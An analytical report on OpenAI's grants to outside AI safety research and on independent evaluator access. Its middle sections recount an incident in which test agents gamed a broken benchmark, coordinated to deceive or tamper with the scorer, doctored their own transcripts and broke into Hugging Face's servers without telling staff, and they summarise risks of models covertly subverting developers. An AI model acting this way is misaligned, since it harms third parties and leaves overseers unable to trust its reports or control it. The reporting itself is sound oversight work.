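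Eleven grantees received more than $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each, in a competition that drew over 100 proposals. Several study questions that also come up in tests of OpenAI's models. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming in AI agents without access to the models' internal workings. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The company Nemesys Insights is running an uplift study that appears to concern industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories.

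Apollo and SecureBio also test OpenAI's models before release, so the fund supports some organizations that already work with the company. It has also supported others, such as a University of Toronto team that studies how AI models in a group might sanction one another's behavior.

The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. Such projects may produce useful results quickly, but they leave researchers less freedom to choose their own questions.

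### How the Alignment Project chose its researchers

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with $7.5 million, then worth about £5.6 million. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several other donors also joined, bringing the total to £27 million.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. It then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals in depth, and 60 projects won funding.

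OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money did not influence this process and only let UK AISI fund more vetted projects. This is credible because UK AISI had designed the program and collected a large pool of reviewed proposals before OpenAI announced its contribution.

UK AISI has two possible conflicts of interest. It needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the company's models before release, and it now also runs a fund that OpenAI helps pay for. The money goes to outside researchers, not to the institute's testers, which reduces the concern.

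The other possible conflict involves the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, not OpenAI. He is one of the expert advisers who guide the project's research focus, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won a grant. It is unclear whether the advisers have any say over individual awards.

### What OpenAI's fifth of the money bought

OpenAI provided about 21% of the £27 million, enough for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant of £450,000. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects of that size. The new donors added enough for another 27, and OpenAI supplied almost half of their money.

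This is only a rough guide to how much additional research OpenAI made possible. UK AISI pooled the donations, so no particular project can be attributed to OpenAI. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and OpenAI's contribution would cover only five or six of the largest. If UK AISI funded the best proposals first, the extra money paid for lower-ranked ones, which may have cost more or less than average.

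The sum also doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI. Another donor might have given the money, or UK AISI might have cut every budget a little and funded the same 60 teams. Some winners could probably have found money elsewhere, since they include well-known professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. It would help to know how many of the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out carried out their projects anyway.

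### From economic theory to the mathematics of training

LawZero is using its grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive or pursue a hidden aim. The system also tracks its sources and how trustworthy they are, to help it separate facts from opinions.

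The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on rules and incentives for AI systems. Part of it concerns memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which an employer can't do with an employee. Suppose an assistant remembers which answers pleased a user and gradually learns to flatter that user. Deleting some of those memories might prevent this but could also make the assistant less helpful. Bergemann and Morris want to give developers and governments a systematic way to weigh such trade-offs.

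At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimizers can produce capable models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether researchers can use it to steer training toward safer solutions, which predictability alone would not guarantee.

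UK AISI announced these awards less than a year ago, so it is too early to judge the projects by their results. Like the Fast Grants, the Alignment Project has held only one round so far. UK AISI originally planned to open another in the summer of 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely that year, though it expects to run other academic grants.

### The OpenAI Foundation's much larger fund

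The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has far more to give. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Almost all of that value depends on OpenAI's share price, and the Foundation can't give it out as it could cash.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to two causes, curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. It has set no deadline and has not announced how it will divide the money. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Bret Taylor promised at least $1 billion within a year for these two causes, as well as for economic research and community programs.

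Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience program, which covers defenses against pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. For model safety, the Foundation wants to support independent organizations that evaluate models, stronger industry standards, and basic research on alignment. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba cites electricity as a precedent, since independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories helped make it safe.

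When Zaremba's essay appeared in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is 17 times what OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project, but the money covers all four areas, and the share for model safety is not public. Zaremba promised to name the recipients soon, but in the autumn the resilience link on the Foundation's home page still led to the essay instead of a list of grants.

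The Foundation has been more open about its other programs.

| Program | Announced grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Community groups, 2025 fund | $50 million | 208 groups in the first wave, then mainly health organizations |
| Community groups, 2026 fund | $50 million | 163 nonprofits, all named |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Research institutions |
| Public health data | More than $125 million | Nonprofits and universities, with examples named |
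| AI resilience | More than $130 million being finalized | Few made public |

The community grants are also unrestricted, so a nonprofit can spend the money as it sees fit. Recipients of the 2026 grants can use a competitor's AI products or none at all, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The health data grants, by contrast, pay for specific products, such as open datasets that show how the body absorbs potential drugs. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that such datasets may never exist otherwise, because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The same argument applies to publicly available tests of AI models.

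Safety research received little or nothing in the OpenAI Foundation's first months under its new name. The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, and *Update on the People-First AI Fund* shows that it awarded $40.5 million to community groups that December. If the two figures count the same payments, only about $500,000 was left for everything else.

Spending has since grown quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese article based on a New York Times report, says that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

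### A grant to an organization that tests OpenAI

In the clearest public example from the resilience program, the Foundation gave the nonprofit SecureBio $17.2 million to detect new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio reads the genetic material in each sample without deciding in advance what to look for, so it could notice an engineered virus that isn't on any list of known threats. It wants to cut the time between sample and result from fourteen days to three.

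This is safety work in a broad sense. It would protect people from a pandemic whether or not AI helped cause it, but it won't make any model safer. Better defenses might lead developers to relax their own safeguards, even though early detection would prevent only part of the harm from an attack.

The grant also creates a possible conflict of interest, because another team at SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risk. SecureBio says that this team has its own leadership and budget and that the Foundation's money can pay only for disease detection. The grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say.

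There is some evidence that this separation works. In April 2026, while the Foundation was still considering the $17.2 million grant, SecureBio published a critical evaluation of GPT-5.5. On several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the information by solving a closely related problem. OpenAI had paid for that evaluation, too. The pending grant did not stop SecureBio from publishing criticism, but one report can't rule out that its criticism will gradually soften over many years, particularly if it hopes for another grant.

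The Foundation is also less separate from OpenAI than UK AISI is, and it has hired several of the company's former staff. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, joined its board. His appointment adds expertise in alignment but doesn't change where the Foundation's wealth comes from.

### Children and AI: leaving the conclusions to researchers

In November 2026, at the Paris Peace Forum, OpenAI promised $2 million for research on how AI affects children. The money goes to a scientific network within an international coalition on children's rights and will help researchers develop shared tools for measuring risks and benefits.

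Under the terms in OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, research teams control their own conclusions, and the findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. A commitment like this prevents publication bias. If ten teams studied whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier and only the three with reassuring answers published, readers would get the wrong impression even if every paper were honest.

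However, in its announcement, OpenAI does not offer the researchers studying children data on how young people use ChatGPT. Even with the right to publish, their work would be weaker without such data, because they would have to rely on surveys, experiments and volunteers who share their conversations.

OpenAI still awards some grants itself. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, with $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*. More than 400 organizations had applied. According to Scientific American, one grant went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that will develop an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI.

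### How the sums compare

| Program | Amount | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Grant Program, 2023 | $1 million in cash and credits | OpenAI |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million, including Schmidt's share | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | More than $10 million from all donors | Managed by the Meridian Institute, then the Frontier Model Forum |
| Contest on gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | $500,000 in prizes | Experts from OpenAI and other laboratories |
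| Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5 million from OpenAI | UK AISI |
| Cybersecurity credits, 2026 | $10 million in API credits | OpenAI |
| AI resilience grants, 2026 | More than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation |
| Policy grants, 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | OpenAI |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, 2026 | $1 billion, mainly as credit for OpenAI's products | OpenAI |
| Research on children and AI, 2026 | $2 million | Not announced |

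Excluding the AI Safety Fund and the programs that consist mainly of credits, OpenAI's own commitments come to about $22 million over three and a half years. This total is probably too high, because it includes Schmidt's money and the credits in the first cybersecurity program. OpenAI has offered about 45 times that total in Daybreak credit.

It would be more useful to compare the grants with what OpenAI spends on its own safety research. Outsiders lack the figures for this.

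Independent funders provide a better comparison. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has distributed $7 billion since 2011, mostly from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It expects to give about $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of its money goes to global health and animal welfare, so these totals are a poor measure of its AI safety funding.

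In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. That is more than all of OpenAI's direct commitments in the $22 million estimate, and about as much as the funding for the entire Alignment Project, which has 60 teams and more than a dozen backers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Redwood and similar organizations clearly would not exist without philanthropy. OpenAI hired Redwood to help analyze a security incident in 2026.

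### When AI wealth pays for AI safety

Coefficient's early money came from Facebook, but more of its future money may come from AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic's executives. He also cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away about $37 billion a year, though only part of it would go to AI safety.

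*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being examined. If their shares fell sharply, safety groups could lose funding even though the models already in use would be no safer. A 1% fall in the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings would erase about $1.7 billion, more than ten times the resilience grants. An evaluator that the Foundation supports could cause such a fall by publishing a serious finding.

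The best reply is that donors have less influence when someone else selects the projects. This argument is convincing for the Alignment Project, where a government institute runs the selection and OpenAI provides only a fifth of the money. If OpenAI withdrew, the program would shrink but could continue. It is weaker for the AI Safety Fund, now that the companies' association manages the fund, and weaker still for the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses its own grantees.

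Letting another body choose the grantees also can't correct a donor's choice of field. In its announcement of the Alignment Project grant, OpenAI argues that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theories and unconventional ideas. This division of labor is sensible for finding new alignment methods, but if funders followed it everywhere, outsiders would have plenty of money for theory and little chance to check how OpenAI's most advanced models behave.

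More money may not be enough to build an independent field. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* asks whether there are enough capable people to use such large sums. Berger told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff, and sees philanthropy as a way to train experts whom regulators could later hire. Those experts will need steady jobs until then, which a donor could fund by paying for several years in advance. This would also let a fund support the donor's critics without worrying about next year's funding.

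## July–December 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the embedded assessors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was under way. The incident started a public argument about how much access outsiders need. By November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organizations whose staff would work on its premises.

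### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the company calls highly persistent. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

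METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a fault in the benchmark. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw didn't provide a way in. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software, and one of them turned part of that system into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

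The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully just by submitting the flags. Instead, they started large joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it.

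The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 as part of this effort. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The attack wound down on July 12 after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time.

Agents working together achieved things that none could have alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents also altered the record of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

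Many of the agents recognized that attacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most continued anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using the access it had gained. Only a few considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did.

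OpenAI can repair a broken benchmark and separate its agents more carefully. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Six days on the premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29 for a planned two-day visit. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clarify this and run more experiments. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, so they returned on August 15 and 16 to examine a fuller set. METR published the findings on August 26.

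The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought, but a small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own inquiry, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The outside investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not say whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its remedies would work. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on their investigation, but the investigators did not see it in advance or check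 its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them word for word, and METR paraphrased some of the others. A statement at the top of the public version says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

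METR also edited the text's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, whereas it had left the tone of its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max unchanged. METR admitted in a footnote that it worried its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This worry affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its substantive claims.

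Evaluators rarely describe this kind of pressure so openly, though critics of outside testing often suspect it. The investigators still published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, and the company gave them more data when they complained about gaps.

### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

Most earlier outside tests, including those by METR and Apollo Research, took place shortly before a release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

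Part of the argument is that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public, and the model can do harm during that period. It might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. An evaluator who receives only the version intended for release would start work after the harm had happened.

Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. The same model is more dangerous if monitoring misses some of its activity or staff respond slowly to a warning. An evaluator with access only to the model can't examine the monitoring or the staff response. The third problem is that models increasingly recognize tests, as Apollo had found in its own work with OpenAI.

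The incident fits the argument well. One of the models was internal, and the agents' cooperation depended on a shared system at OpenAI that an outside test would probably not reproduce. But the finished models had shown warning signs. METR had reported in June how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, though a test of single agents could not show that hundreds of them might organize to cheat together.

It is less certain that evaluators inside OpenAI would have prevented the attack. It grew out of a message board that was less than three days old, and even afterwards METR's investigators needed three visits and more data from OpenAI to piece together what had happened. Embedded evaluators might have had a better chance with the earlier incidents in training, which could have prompted OpenAI to isolate its agents more strictly before July. Apollo also had a stake in its conclusion, since it had been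 taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

Apollo Research (2026) had made a broader case for deeper access in May, before the incident. It warned that governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims that a developer could keep control of its models. That would make it harder to apply laws that rely on such claims, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and to check the safety of models that governments buy for sensitive work.

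### Altman's pledge and the White House Accord

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already pledged to embed evaluators with similar access, and the details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people in the field.

"Employee-like access" suggests much more than permission to test a model. Employees can usually ask a colleague why a decision was made, follow discussions unrelated to their own project, and come across problems nobody asked them to look for. They also have duties of confidentiality, so such access need not include a right to publish.

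Two weeks after that promise, on September 29, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under the Accord, companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

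OpenAI later presented its embedded assessments as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger promise. A company can meet a commitment to hire an outside auditor while showing the auditor only what it has agreed to show, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could look further.

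### Three dismissals

That autumn, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside organizations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR.

OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information and denied retaliating against them. The three said contact with outside groups was part of their work. Both statements could be true, since an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators may still tell them something the company has not cleared. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared, with whom, and what permission they had.

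After the dismissals, the three said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argued that the firings showed the dangers of letting AI companies regulate themselves. People who help AI whistleblowers wrote that opinion article. The firings alone don't show that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone.

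The dismissals may affect the embedded assessments whatever the reason for them. Assessors learn a lot from employees who volunteer information, and employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information may volunteer less. Clear written rules about what staff can tell an assessor would reduce their fear of speaking.

### The agreements of November 16

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, which focuses on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. Each of the four organizations has its own task and terms.

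| Organization | Team, time and pay | What it assesses | What it can examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with no payment beyond costs | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only |
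| METR | No payment under its standard policy, which allows free API credits | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | Problems in training runs, and the models' alignment | The models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own platform | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

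Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. The first claim is worth checking because, according to Apollo, its earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favor whatever they expected a grader to reward over a user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

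Transluce will mainly judge OpenAI's tests. Suppose the company has a test for deception that its models nearly always pass. The models may be honest, or the scenarios may be so artificial that the models recognize them as tests. Transluce can compare the test with transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and try its own tests on the same models. If it finds that the test misses deception, that will also cast doubt on any safety claim that relies on the test. Transluce calls the pilot a first step, and both organizations intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

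OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In a separate project, METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

Goodfire's work is closer to testing capacity. OpenAI's staff will use the results to make safety improvements, which Mowshowitz writes looks a lot like contract work. The work is no less useful for that, and interpretability researchers inside OpenAI can study models they could never download. But Goodfire will probably produce a different kind of result from an organization whose main product is a public report.

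The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, reportedly declined to be bought. It is also backed by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

### Who may talk to whom

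Apollo's team can speak with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce's published terms cover models, tests and documents but don't list interviews with staff.

Apollo can't publish what it hears, even in an approved conversation, on the speaker's word alone. If an engineer said, for example, that a safeguard was switched off for a week during training, Apollo would have to establish the fact independently, perhaps from the company's records, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

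This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a serious accusation. It also gives OpenAI a chance to prepare an official answer to anything its staff reveal. Apollo's right to report a refusal is important because readers could not otherwise tell whether an assessor had found nothing or had been unable to confirm what people said.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Vetting is hard to avoid for people who will see unreleased models, but a company could use it to exclude a critic.

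### What the assessors can publish

Apollo and Transluce both accepted redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce's agreement allows redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Both organizations can explain publicly how the redactions affected their conclusions. These terms are better for the assessors than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval for a whole publication.

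Transluce also negotiated the right to report what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and what difference that made. This gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse requests without good cause. Readers can also use a public list of refused requests to see where to be cautious, even though redactions can hide facts.

The most restrictive term in Transluce's agreement bans it from publishing results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The ban would have covered the internal model in the Hugging Face incident. METR worked under different terms in August and could describe that model's part in the attack. Under the November agreement, Transluce could publish a similar finding only if OpenAI released the model. Part of Apollo's case for embedding evaluators was that dangerous behavior can occur before a release. If other contracts contain the same ban, the public may learn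 least about the models that the new access was meant to cover.

However, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among the program's general protocols, so the other assessors may have a similar route.

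The committee's only duty is to OpenAI's mission, and it is supposed to be able to stop the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. Those nine also have duties to a business whose investors want returns. Whether the committee can judge a dispute between an assessor and the company independently therefore depends partly on which directors serve on it.

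### AEF-1 and the limits of disclosure

Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure standard. If every evaluator reported its access, pay and publication rights in the same format, readers could compare evaluations more easily and see, for example, which evaluators had chosen their own tests.

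Bak-Coleman argues that the standard allows evaluators to appear more independent than they are. On December 3, 2026, he illustrated this with a hypothetical evaluator who used to work for an AI company and gave his shares in it to his sister when he left. While evaluating the company, the evaluator receives a job offer from it at four times his salary.

He objects in particular to the standard's treatment of family, friends and colleagues. He also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but doesn't explicitly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic's backing of Goodfire, for example, could make Goodfire more willing to criticize OpenAI, but it could also lead OpenAI to dismiss a critical finding as the work of a rival's partner. Disclosure lets readers consider both possibilities, although it doesn't show how large the influence is.

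OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could deal with job moves if the periods are long enough. But disclosure cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. METR's footnote about the Hugging Face investigation shows that an organization can feel that pressure even when it refuses payment and is candid about its working conditions. A legal right of access would address the pressure more directly, because evaluators would not need the company's goodwill to get access.

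### Is it employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, "The assessors have very narrow scopes to their access." She thought only two of the four organizations were really allowed to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

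Slack messages would be especially useful for questions about the company's conduct. A training log can show that a model misbehaved, but messages between engineers might show that they noticed, disagreed about how serious it was and postponed a fix to meet a deadline. But Slack also contains personal conversations, trade secrets and legal advice, so few companies would open all their channels to outsiders. OpenAI could instead provide selected channels or let an assessor request a search on a particular incident.

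Korbak made a more basic objection, that auditors with employee-level access are different from people "hired to do a specific job." He called Altman's September phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

Lama Ahmad, now OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it had chosen these because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list.

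Ahmad's answer supports the value of the program but does little to show that OpenAI has kept its promise. The assessors can see training records, internal tests and unreleased models that almost no outsider had examined before, and a focused study of one training run may produce better evidence than general permission to look around. But Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so at least in the first phase, OpenAI has not delivered what Altman described.

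Mowshowitz similarly praises the choice of organizations and welcomes a voluntary program, but says that it falls short of the pledge. Transluce's planned 2027 assessment will be an early test of whether access grows. OpenAI has agreed in principle that the assessment should be broader and deeper, but the two organizations have not settled the details.

### What redaction did to a report on Anthropic

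METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of what the embedded assessors may publish. METR examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, but much of the evidence was redacted from the published version.

According to NPR, the assessment still raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation. A heavily redacted report can therefore inform the public if the evaluator is free to state its conclusion. But readers who doubt METR's judgment can't check its reasoning against the hidden evidence.

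The Hugging Face investigation gave readers more evidence: 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, counts of messages, and METR's account of how it had analyzed them. Evidence about an accident that is already public may be easier to release than evidence about a company's research methods, which competitors would like to copy. Much of what the embedded assessors will study at OpenAI concerns such methods. Their conclusions may therefore reach the public with less supporting evidence than METR could give in August, even though the assessors see more.

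### Auditors by the end of the year

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The other five are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

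The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors about a month before those standards are due. An auditor hired in December won't yet have the complete list of requirements to check. This order may make sense if the auditors spend January learning how each company works, but it also means a company could pick its auditor before anyone has decided what a good audit should cover.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could use one of its four embedded assessors to meet the deadline. Their current assignments are to study particular risks, not to check whether the whole company follows its own rules. Transluce's six-week assignment was not due to start until early December, so it will end in January, and Apollo's four-month assignment will end later.

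From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Such rules make it harder for a developer to end outside scrutiny after an unwelcome finding, although the developer may still choose who examines it.

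AVERI, an organization that promotes AI audits, supported the Illinois law. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. In its framework, AVERI distinguishes four levels of assurance and says that a credible audit requires deep, secure access to non-public information. As of December 5, there was no public sign that OpenAI had chosen its auditor or decided how much that auditor would see.
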